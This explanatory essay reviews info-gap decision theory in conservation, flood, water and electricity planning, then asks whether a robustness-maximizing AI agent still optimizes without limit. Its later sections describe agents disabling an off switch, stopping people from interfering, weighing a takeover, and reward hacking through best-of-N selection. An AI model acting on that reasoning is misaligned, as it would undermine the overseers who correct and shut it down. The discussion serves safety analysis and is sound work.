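Continued use of info-gap analysis shows that researchers find it workable, but does not show that it protects more species. The success of careful planning in general is not evidence for the method either. Beher (2024), in *10 years of decision-making for biodiversity conservation actions*, says that decision science can increase the chances of achieving conservation aims, and lists practices such as setting measurable objectives, considering constraints and exploring uncertainty. A team that does an info-gap analysis may benefit from stating its objectives clearly, but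 it would get the same benefit if it maximized expected utility instead.

To separate these effects, researchers could apply several methods to the information available at the time of many past decisions, then compare how often each method's choice met the original requirement. The main obstacle is that managers usually try only one option, so the results of the others remain unknown. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher can set the true conditions and try every option. But the result would depend on how wrong the researcher made the estimates, so a fair test would need a realistic record of how wrong ecologists' estimates usually are.

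## What has it added to flood, water and engineering design?

Engineers are often better placed than conservation managers to use info-gap theory, because a physical model can supply a good nominal estimate and the performance requirement is usually clear. For example, the load on a beam must stay below its breaking point, contamination in drinking water must stay within the legal limit, and a river must stay below the top of a town's flood wall. But engineers also have older ways of allowing for error, so an info-gap analysis is useful only if it provides information that those methods do not.

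### A beam under an uncertain load

The Technion's list of engineering applications includes the design of a cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end. Suppose a two-metre cantilever carries an estimated even load of 1,000 newtons per metre. Load farther from the wall has more leverage. The bending moment at the wall, which is the load's total turning effect there, is 2,000 newton-metres, and the beam breaks at 3,000.

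This beam has a traditional safety factor of 3,000/2,000 = 1.5. For an info-gap analysis, suppose the load at each point may differ from its estimate by any fraction up to h. The worst bending moment is then 2,000(1 + h), so the robustness is 0.5. This is the safety factor minus one, so the two measures rank any set of such beams the same way.

An energy model limits the total squared error along the beam. With this model, the worst moment is about 2,000 + 2,309h, and the robustness is 0.43. In the worst case, the load equals the estimate at the wall and rises steadily to 75% above it at the free end. This gives the engineer a little more information than the safety factor does, because it shows where extra weight would do most harm.

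Info-gap analysis can lead to a different choice of design than a safety factor does when the designs are vulnerable to different errors. In the earlier example of holes drilled in a plate, the safety factor always favours the unpolished hole because its predicted stress is lower, but the info-gap analysis favours the polished hole if the stress limit is high enough.

### How much of a spill to remove

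Harp and Vesselinov used an energy model for the contaminated site at Los Alamos. They estimated that the contaminant would enter the aquifer at 1,000 kg a year per metre of depth if nobody removed any, and that this flow would fall by about 5% a year. Removing half the contaminant would halve the flow. The robustness of a clean-up plan at any given time is

(legal limit − estimated concentration) / (largest rise that one unit of error can cause)

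The plan's overall score is the lowest value at any time, because the water must always be within the limit.

Harp and Vesselinov give the limit as 25 kg per cubic metre and report that the concentration would exceed it if nobody removed anything. But with their formula and parameters, the estimated concentration in that case peaks at about 21. Their results fit a limit of 20. The table compares their results with those for a limit of 25.

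| Share removed | Robustness as reported | Robustness if the limit is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The discrepancy matters most for the option of leaving the spill alone, which fails at the lower limit and has a small margin at the higher one.

The energy model limits the error over the whole period, so a robustness of 0.39 allows the flow to differ from its estimate by more than 39% in a single year. For example, a one-year surge a decade after the clean-up could more than double the flow without breaking the limit. The model therefore suits a site where a single wet year might wash down a large amount.

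Harp and Vesselinov suggest removing between 10% and 75% if the managers can accept some risk, and more if they cannot. That range is too wide to settle the decision. They recommend plotting robustness against cost, which typically rises sharply as the share removed increases. The managers would then see the cost of each extra unit of robustness, but would still have to decide how much robustness to pay for.

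### Flood defences with short records

Flood planners need to estimate how high a river will rise in, say, the worst year in a hundred, but they may have only a few decades of records. They can add data by pooling the records of similar rivers, a method called regional frequency analysis. Hine and Hall (2010), in *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis*, applied info-gap theory to such estimates for sites in the catchment of the River Trent in England.

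Hydrologists summarize each river's floods by their L-moments, which are measures of average size, spread and lopsidedness that a few extreme floods do not distort much. Similar rivers have similar but not identical L-moments, so a flood curve fitted to the whole group may be wrong for any one river. The curve is a probability distribution that describes how floods vary from year to year. Hine and Hall built an info-gap model around it to describe how wrong it may be.

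Estimates of flood depth also depend on the hydraulic model, which converts river flow into water levels. Hine and Hall used an energy model for its errors, first for a simple uniform channel and then in a more realistic two-dimensional model. Earlier, in *Info-gap analysis of flood model calibration* (2006), they had allowed for errors in estimates of the energy that water loses as it moves down the channel. Engineers make these estimates by adjusting the model to fit scarce and sometimes unreliable data. Hine and Hall noted that the best option under the assumed conditions may perform better or worse than expected.

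A simplified example shows why it helps to consider both kinds of error together. Suppose a town wants its annual chance of flooding to be at most 1%, and is considering a 4.5-metre wall. The fitted curve is a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for yearly maximum floods, with a location of 2 metres and a scale, which sets how much the floods vary, of 0.4 metres. If the curve is right, the river rises above 3.84 metres in one year in a hundred and above the wall in about one year in 520.

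The wall still meets the requirement if the true scale is up to 36% higher than estimated. If the hydraulic model may also understate the depth by one centimetre for every 1% of error in the scale, the wall can tolerate an error of only 23%. An engineer who checked the flood curve but trusted the hydraulic model would overstate the margin by more than half.

Hine and Hall compared three engineering options in an idealized case in *Analysing the Robustness of Engineering Decisions to Hydraulic Model and Hydrological Uncertainties* (2007). Their 2010 paper ends with an example of a flood management decision that allows for hydraulic model and hydrological errors. These studies make a good case for including both kinds of error in one analysis, but as demonstrations of a method, they cannot show whether it leads to better defences.

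Their main assumption in 2010 was that the true value lies to some extent clustered around the estimate, although nobody knows how tightly. Sniedovich objects in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that Ben-Haim's books contain no such assumption. He also quotes a 2009 report for the Environment Agency, the body responsible for flood defence in England. The report describes a similar assumption, made in an earlier flood study by Hall and Harvey, as paradoxical under severe uncertainty.

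For rivers, though, the assumption is reasonable, because the differences among similar rivers are evidence of how wrong the fitted curve may be. Hine and Hall did well to state the assumption openly. It is hardest to check for rivers without gauges, because there is no local record to show whether the river is typical of its group. Hine and Hall consider info-gap analysis particularly appropriate for these rivers.

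### Water supply and electricity

Water companies in England and Wales have traditionally planned for the expected supply and demand over 25 years, plus a safety margin called headroom. To calculate headroom, they put probability distributions on the uncertain quantities and take a chosen percentile of the combined result. Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012), in *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty*, tested info-gap as an alternative on the Drift reservoir in Cornwall, which meets about 89% of local demand. They compared 81 options, including eight ways to increase supply, nine efficiency programmes and 60 schemes for households to collect rainwater or reuse water from baths and sinks.

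Korteling and colleagues started from the same central forecasts as the standard method, then made the uncertain quantities worse together, step by step, with less water flowing in, more demand and fewer households saving water. Four of the quantities could worsen until the reservoir was empty, while the others stopped at the edge of the range used for headroom.

Some options that performed worse than others when errors were small performed better once errors exceeded the headroom range. The standard method could not have revealed this because it does not cover errors that large. When at least half the population took part, efficiency measures and rainwater collection could match or outperform some supply options.

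Expanding the reservoir was still the best way to keep water available. Korteling and colleagues favoured combinations of rainwater collection, water reuse, efficiency measures and regional transfers only after they also considered cost, carbon emissions, the effect on the river, reliance on regional supplies and public acceptance. Some of these criteria were rough. For public acceptance, for instance, they gave reservoir expansion a score of 8 and efficiency measures a score of 3, where lower is better.

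The planners know in advance which direction is worse for each quantity, so they can worsen all the quantities together. This saves a great deal of computing because they do not have to run the model for every combination of values.

Electricity planners often use info-gap theory in the same way, as a form of robust optimization that is easy to compute. Suppose an operator must supply 1,000 megawatt-hours tomorrow and expects 400 from wind. One power station can provide 500 at a cost of 40 each, and gas can provide the rest at 100 each, so the expected cost is 30,000. If the operator can spend 36,000, it can buy another 60 megawatt-hours of gas, which covers a wind shortfall of 15% from the forecast. The operator does not have to search for the worst case, because less wind always costs more.

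The calculation becomes harder if too much wind can also cause problems, such as overloading a power line. The worst case may then be strong wind in one place and weak wind in another. An operator who tested only low wind everywhere would overstate the plan's robustness.

### Comparisons with other methods

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, ran into this difficulty when they planned 50 years of water supply for part of Sussex in southern England. They combined 72 possible sequences of river flow with four levels of demand to make 288 scenarios. They accepted a plan in a scenario if the risk of shortage, which combined the number of days and the volume of the shortage, was no higher than over the previous 50 years. The existing system would have fallen short on 20 days over those years.

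For the info-gap analysis, Roach and colleagues ranked the river flows by how severe a shortage they would cause in the existing system. To test a plan, they started in the middle of the ranking and moved outwards to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the plan coped. When it failed in one scenario, the search continued in other directions until failures blocked every route, whereas Ben-Haim's rule stops at the first failure. The plan's score was the number of scenarios it had passed. Roach and colleagues evaluated 28,000 plans this way. For robust optimization, they used a search algorithm to look for cheap plans that worked in as many of the 288 scenarios as possible.

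The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Starting from the middle of the ranking, a planner had to spend over £60 million to reach a robustness of just 2%. Roach and colleagues explain that when a plan fails one scenario, the search can stop before it reaches others that the plan could have handled. For example, one scenario may have a moderate drought in its first decade, and another, ranked as more severe, may have a worse drought in its fourth. A plan that adds a reservoir in the third decade fails the first scenario but passes the second. If the search stops at the first, the second doesn't count towards the plan's robustness.

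However, the scoring made this result almost inevitable. The info-gap score included only the scenarios that the search reached, while robust optimization counted every success. A plan could therefore never score higher under info-gap, and one that scored 70% may have worked in many more scenarios than that. The comparison shows that info-gap analysis is poorly suited to a list of separate scenarios, but it exaggerates how much more a planner must pay for the same protection.

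The choice of method also affected which projects were selected. The info-gap plans often included a large new reservoir at the start, while robust optimization favoured a cheaper scheme to reuse treated waste water, followed by other sources later. Both methods consistently chose a new intake on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. A planner can use such agreement to decide which projects to start with.

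Roach and colleagues also tested the objection that info-gap results depend on the starting estimate. They repeated the analysis from a milder and a more severe estimate, and the best plans hardly changed, especially the more robust ones. If a plan works over a large region, that region will usually include all three estimates. They warn that the starting estimate may matter more in a more complex system.

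Other comparisons have had mixed results. Roach and colleagues cite a 2013 study of water supply in which info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making led to different plans. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied the same two methods to greenhouse gas emissions and reached "similar but not identical" recommendations. This comparison is particularly informative because Robert Lempert helped develop Robust Decision Making and Jim Hall had used info-gap theory for years.

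Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* discusses a 2011 draft that compared four strategies for the climate problem over 2,662 combinations of uncertain values. The draft's economic model allowed for a costly collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation if carbon dioxide rose above an unknown threshold.

Hall and colleagues attribute the differences between the two methods to the order of the analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of imprecise probabilities. The methods can easily agree if a strategy's failures all lie in one direction from the estimate. They are more likely to disagree about a strategy like option Y in the earlier example.

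Sniedovich asks why the draft used a local analysis, since four strategies and 2,662 combinations give only 10,648 results, which a computer can check one by one. This is a good objection for a problem of that size. He also complains that the draft did not specify how to calculate the results, so nobody could check whether the locally robust strategies were robust over the whole range. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both summarize trade-offs to inform the decision maker's judgement. Sniedovich replies that Ben-Haim's books do tell the decision maker to choose the most robust option. The draft's more modest description is closer to how planners can sensibly use the method.

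### Has it changed what engineers build?

Engineers and planners still use info-gap theory. For example, *Info-gap assessment of cost-effectiveness for flood-mitigation scenarios* (Bokhove, 2025) presents a graphical tool for explaining flood plans to decision makers, with the stream Haigh Beck as the test case. But most of the studies described here show what the method would recommend, not what anyone built because of it. The Sussex water company's own plan already included the intake on the River Arun, which was in use by 2015, so its construction is no evidence that the analysis changed anything.

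Official planning may seldom use such methods. *Lost in Projection*, a study of climate risk and vulnerability assessments, found that only two of them (8.3%) showed how to bring deep uncertainty into adaptation decisions. One was from Gibraltar, which based its plans on where it was vulnerable instead of on one expected future. This approach is similar in spirit to info-gap theory, but a planner can follow it without calculating a robustness score.

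The strongest evidence that info-gap theory affects decisions comes from cases where it reveals something standard practice leaves out. In Cornwall, it showed that the ranking of options could change outside the headroom range. In the flood studies, it combined errors that engineers might otherwise have considered separately. For the beam with a fractional load error, it only restated the safety factor.

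None of these studies measured whether the recommended design performed better in use. Floods and droughts are too rare to test this quickly, but engineers could test it on small mechanical parts. They could design a bracket by several methods at the same cost, make a hundred of each design with ordinary manufacturing errors, and load them until they broke. If the info-gap brackets met the specification more often than those designed with a safety factor or a probability distribution, that would be direct evidence for the method.

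Such a test would also show how far the method's success depends on good information. The main objections to info-gap theory are weakest in engineering, because engineers usually know what counts as failure, have a fairly accurate model and can measure typical errors. But a factory that has measured a thousand brackets can also estimate probabilities, so it may have less need for info-gap. The method is probably most useful for a new design with a clear failure limit and sound physics, when engineers have made too few copies to know how often the design will fail.

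## Does an agent that maximizes robustness still optimize without limit?

An engineer who uses info-gap theory decides at some point that a design is robust enough and stops adding steel. The rule has no stopping point, because it selects the option with the greatest robustness. This could matter if an AI system applied the rule to its own plans. Many AI safety researchers worry about optimization pressure, which is how hard a decision procedure pushes towards extreme values of the quantity it ranks options by. The system would aim only for a good-enough result, but it might put strong optimization pressure on robustness.

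### Why satisficing looked safer

Maximizers are a worry partly because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can give three answers to a question. Each answer's reward score reflects both its true acceptability and something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward score |
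|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a good guide to the two common answers, but a system that maximizes it always gives answer 3, the worst one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure usually stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained controller would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.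 Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that optimization needs some limit because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm.

Satisficing seems to provide a natural limit. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates its appeal with an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips. The agent meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer that always valued more paperclips would keep making them, and one that valued only the first ten might keep counting them to make sure it had ten.

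### Armstrong's objections

Armstrong nevertheless thinks that satisficers could be as dangerous as maximizers. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself usually loses no expected utility by becoming a maximizer. If its original plan was complicated and rewriting itself is simple, doing so may be the easiest way to reach its target.

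A reader's comment on the post describes a case in which a satisficer can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and take the ten, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

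Sally needs the rewrite only because she judges each move separately. If she could commit to a whole plan at the start, she could plan to refuse the nine. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that satisficing does not prevent an agent from becoming a maximizer, but it does not show that every satisficer will try to become one.

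In 2015, Armstrong made a different objection, that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If the target in the table is a score of 0.6, answers 1 and 3 both reach it, and satisficing doesn't determine which one the agent gives. Similarly, an agent that has to make one paperclip could press a button that makes one, or seize the factory first and then press the button. Designers who want it to do only the minimum have to build that in.

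Info-gap theory partly answers this objection because it ranks the acceptable options by robustness and usually selects one, but it makes that selection by maximizing robustness.

### The pull towards spare capacity

Ben-Haim's distinction between seeking an adequate result and seeking the best one is useful for a person comparing a few designs. But Ben-Haim acknowledges in his 2012 essay that satisficers and outcome optimizers "both might be optimizing something". If an agent invents its own plans, we also need to know how far it will go to secure an adequate result.

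Suppose an agent must deliver 100 units of some product and can choose its capacity, c. Each unit of error can remove s units of capacity. The example is not Ben-Haim's, but it follows from his definition that

ĥ = (c − 100)/s

If s is 10, a capacity of 130 has a robustness of 3, and a capacity of 1,000 has a robustness of 90. However much capacity the agent has, more would make it more robust. The agent has no use for a 101st delivery, but it still wants as much equipment as an agent that maximizes deliveries. Lowering the requirement to 50 units wouldn't change this, because every plan's robustness would rise by 5 and their ranking would stay the same.

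The result changes if larger systems are more uncertain. The table compares an error scale fixed at 10 with one equal to 10% of capacity and one equal to c²/1,000, where c is capacity.

| Capacity | Robustness if the scale is fixed | If it is 10% of capacity | If it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 400 | 30 | 7.50 | 1.88 |
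| 1,000 | 90 | 9 | 0.90 |

When the scale is 10% of capacity, robustness keeps rising as capacity grows but never reaches 10. Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 raises it only from 9 to 9.9, but an agent that pays nothing for capacity would still take the gain. If the scale grows with the square of capacity, robustness peaks at a capacity of 200 units and then falls.

The last case shows how the info-gap rule can favour caution, as it sometimes does in an innovation dilemma. But this happens only if whoever sets the error scales recognizes that a drastic plan is more uncertain.

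Robustness can also stop rising. If breakdowns could never remove more than 50 units, a capacity of 150 would have unlimited robustness, and so would 200 or 10,000. The agent would then have no reason to want more than 150, but also no reason to avoid 10,000, so Armstrong's objection about undefined behaviour would apply again.

### When people are a source of error

An info-gap model can include anything that might stop the agent from meeting its requirement, including other people. Suppose the agent needs 100 units of capacity and has 150, and each unit of error allows breakdowns to remove 10 units and people to divert another 15. The agent can lose 50 units and still meet its requirement, so its robustness is 50/25 = 2. If it stops people from diverting anything, its robustness rises to 50/10 = 5. Without interfering, it would need a capacity of 225 to be equally robust. It will prefer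 to stop the diversion if that is easier than building 75 more units of capacity.

An off switch creates a stronger incentive. If the model allows for operators switching the system off at any horizon above 1, no amount of capacity can raise the robustness beyond 1, but disabling the switch can. The agent has this incentive even without any desire to survive, because it treats a shutdown as one more way to miss the target.

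The designers could leave the operators out of the info-gap model, which would remove the benefit of disabling the switch. Or they could count an ordered shutdown as a success. The agent would then have no reason to resist shutdown, but if it can guarantee that it provokes a shutdown order, doing so becomes a plan with unlimited robustness.

This problem also arises outside info-gap theory. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier results about power-seeking in maximizers to other decision rules. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization favours resistance to human control, because such control excludes some ways to perform well.

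A related difficulty arises in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which proposes that developers give an AI system the harmless things it wants, such as a high score, as long as they don't catch it undermining them. A system that already gets 99% of what it could want has little to gain from a takeover. But even with limited wants, it can always benefit from a more secure supply, because the developers might break their promise. If it is 90% sure that they will keep it, a takeover becomes attractive once its chance of success exceeds about 89% (0.99 × 0.9).

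Redwood Research also reports a two-run trial in which the author offered Claude Opus 4.6 rewards such as a charity donation. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and in one run it refused to choose. This is too little evidence to show whether the proposal would work.

### Does the most robust plan exploit errors in the model?

An agent that compares many plans is especially exposed to the optimizer's curse, because the best-looking plan tends to be overestimated. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out Smith and Winkler's analysis in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow the same bell curve, the best-looking option will appear better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figure rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

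The curse does not require the options to be equally good. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and no other option has a higher true value. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to.

Robust satisficing, which Ben-Haim offers as "a potential answer", is also subject to the curse. The more plans an agent compares, the more it overestimates the robustness of the one it picks. Suppose ten plans each have a true robustness of 1, and the standard deviation of the estimates equals the error scale. The plan with the highest calculated robustness will then have a calculated value of 2.54 on average. With a million such plans, the average will be about 5.9.

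Errors in the agent's estimates of the error scales add to the problem. Suppose ten plans each have a safety margin of 20 and a true error scale of 10, so each has a true robustness of 2. If the agent's estimate of each scale is independently equally likely to be 5 or 20, the calculated robustness is either 4 or 1. The chance that at least one plan has a calculated robustness of 4 is 99.9%, so the agent will almost always choose a plan whose uncertainty it has underestimated. An outcome optimizer ignores the error scales, so it avoids this mistake. The info-gap agent may also go badly wrong if its model omits a kind of failure, because a plan that can fail only in that way will appear to have unlimited robustness.

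When all the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by its choice, though it misjudges its safety margin. Harm occurs when a bad plan wins, as answer 3 does. Whether info-gap analysis prevents this depends on the error scales. Suppose the answer must score at least 0.5, and the error scale is 0.02 for answer 1 and 0.2 for the much rarer answer 3. Their robustness is 0.12/0.02 = 6 and 0.14/0.2 = 0.7, so the agent gives answer 1. If it wrongly used 0.02 for both, answer 3 would have a robustness of 7, and the agent would give that answer instead.

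*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a similar idea for language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. This can go wrong when the score is reliable only for typical answers. The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × uncertainty

The adjusted score is the worst score at a fixed horizon of uncertainty λ, so choosing the answer with the highest adjusted score applies Wald's maximin rule. Like info-gap analysis, this rule works only if the measure of uncertainty is small for typical answers and large for strange ones.

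### Setting limits on robustness

The simplest remedy is to satisfice robustness as well as the result. The designers could decide that a robustness of 3 is enough, which requires a capacity of 130 if the error scale is 10. They would still need a rule for choosing among the plans that reach 3, such as picking the one with the least capacity. They would also have to judge how large an error is worth guarding against.

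A satisfaction level that the agent cannot reach may be worse than none. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulates an agent that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against that level. Suppose one action yields 0.6 on average and accounts for 70% of past trials, while another yields 0.5 and accounts for the other 30%. If the level is 0.55, they score 0.035 and −0.015, and the agent stays with the better action. If the level is 0.9, they score −0.21 and −0.12, so the agent switches to the worse one. As the worse action's share of trials grows, its score falls and the agent switches back. The simulations confirm that exploration does not settle when the level is too high.

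A threshold limits only the quantity that designers apply it to. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that keeps a language model's safety score above a threshold instead of maximizing it, because maximizing it could make the answers too cautious and weaken the reasoning. This is a sensible use of satisficing, but it limits only the pursuit of safety, so the model can still optimize for its main task without limit.

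Designers could also penalize the agent for using resources, but the right penalty may be hard to set. With a fixed error scale of 10, each unit of capacity adds 0.1 to robustness. The agent would therefore still add capacity without limit if the penalty were 0.09 per unit, but would keep no spare capacity if it were 0.11. If the error scale is instead 10% of capacity, the agent's choice changes more gradually with the penalty. A penalty of 0.025 per unit leads to a capacity of 200, and a penalty of 0.001 leads to a capacity of 1,000.

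A spending limit in the performance requirement fits info-gap theory better. Suppose the agent must deliver 100 units and spend no more than 200. Each unit of capacity has an estimated cost of 1. For each unit of error, that cost can rise by 10% and actual capacity can fall 10 units short of the plan. Adding capacity protects the delivery but leaves less room in the budget for cost increases. The agent still maximizes robustness, but robustness now peaks at 4.1, with a moderate capacity of about 141.

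The limit applies only to what the designers thought to count. If taking over someone else's equipment doesn't count against the budget, the budget won't stop the agent from doing it. Listing everything that the agent must not use or damage is about as hard as writing a correct objective.

### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimization, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from, for example, the top 10%. Very strange actions are rare in the base distribution, so they remain fairly unlikely to be picked.

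Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance is at most one in 100,000 for the first quantilizer and one in 10,000 for the second.

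The three answers show both the benefit and the danger. The table gives the results when the base distribution is the model's usual behaviour and a quantilizer ranks the answers by reward score.

| Part of the distribution used | Chance of answer 3 | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Selecting more strongly can help at first and then do serious harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that it can seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this pattern in methods such as best-of-N. As selection becomes stronger, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it has a single peak, an algorithm can search for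 the best selection strength, but this requires a way to measure the true reward, which Maier and colleagues expect designers of general-purpose systems to lack.

Quantilizers are also less likely than satisficers to hand their decisions to a maximizer. Doing so may be a good way to reach a target, but a quantilizer will seldom do it if it is rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer still has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents, and that it is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that the increases in probability multiply across steps. If an agent separately picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the base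 distribution.

A designer could combine this approach with info-gap theory by drawing at random from the ordinary plans whose robustness is at least 3. If a fifth of ordinary plans qualify, the expected harm is at most five times that of an ordinary plan. The agent would have no reason to seek a robustness of 90, and it would be less exposed to the optimizer's curse because it would not always pick the plan with the highest score.

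### Aiming for a range

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, rejects both maximizing and satisficing. In its view, a satisficer stops before the maximum but still has an objective where more is better, so Goodhart's law remains a danger. The project instead gives agents "aspirations", which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

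*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for such agents. At each step, the agent calculates which expected totals it could still achieve after each action. It then picks an action at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total inside the desired range, and sets a new range for the next situation. Many actions are usually suitable, so designers can add safety criteria that favour conservative ones.

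Those criteria are essential, because the guarantee covers only averages. An agent that had to deliver between 100 and 110 units on average could toss a coin to decide whether to deliver nothing or 210. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's model of its environment is correct. If each action delivered 20% less than the model predicted, an agent aiming for 105 would deliver 84.

Info-gap analysis could help with errors in the model. If every delivery must be between 100 and 110, and errors are equally large in both directions, the most robust plan aims for 105, the middle of the range. But this does not entirely remove the pressure to keep optimizing. With an error scale of s, the plan's robustness is 5/s, which the agent can raise further only by reducing s, that is, by making its surroundings more predictable. If people are the main source of unpredictability, the agent again has a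 reason to control them.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) shows that a gentler form of maximization can have a similar problem. It proposes an agent that increases human power without pushing this to the limit. It concludes from an analysis of simple situations and an experiment in a small simulated world that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers. According to the paper, they might also sometimes refuse to let people pause them, when refusing would increase human power overall.

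Even a well-chosen range may not control how a trained system behaves. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on long tasks, some of which required keeping quantities near a target. The models sometimes began to maximize a single quantity without limit. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude that runaway optimization is still a problem with language models. These models were not info-gap agents, so the experiments do not test Ben-Haim's rule. But they suggest that stating a sufficient level of robustness in a language model's instructions would not reliably make it stop there.
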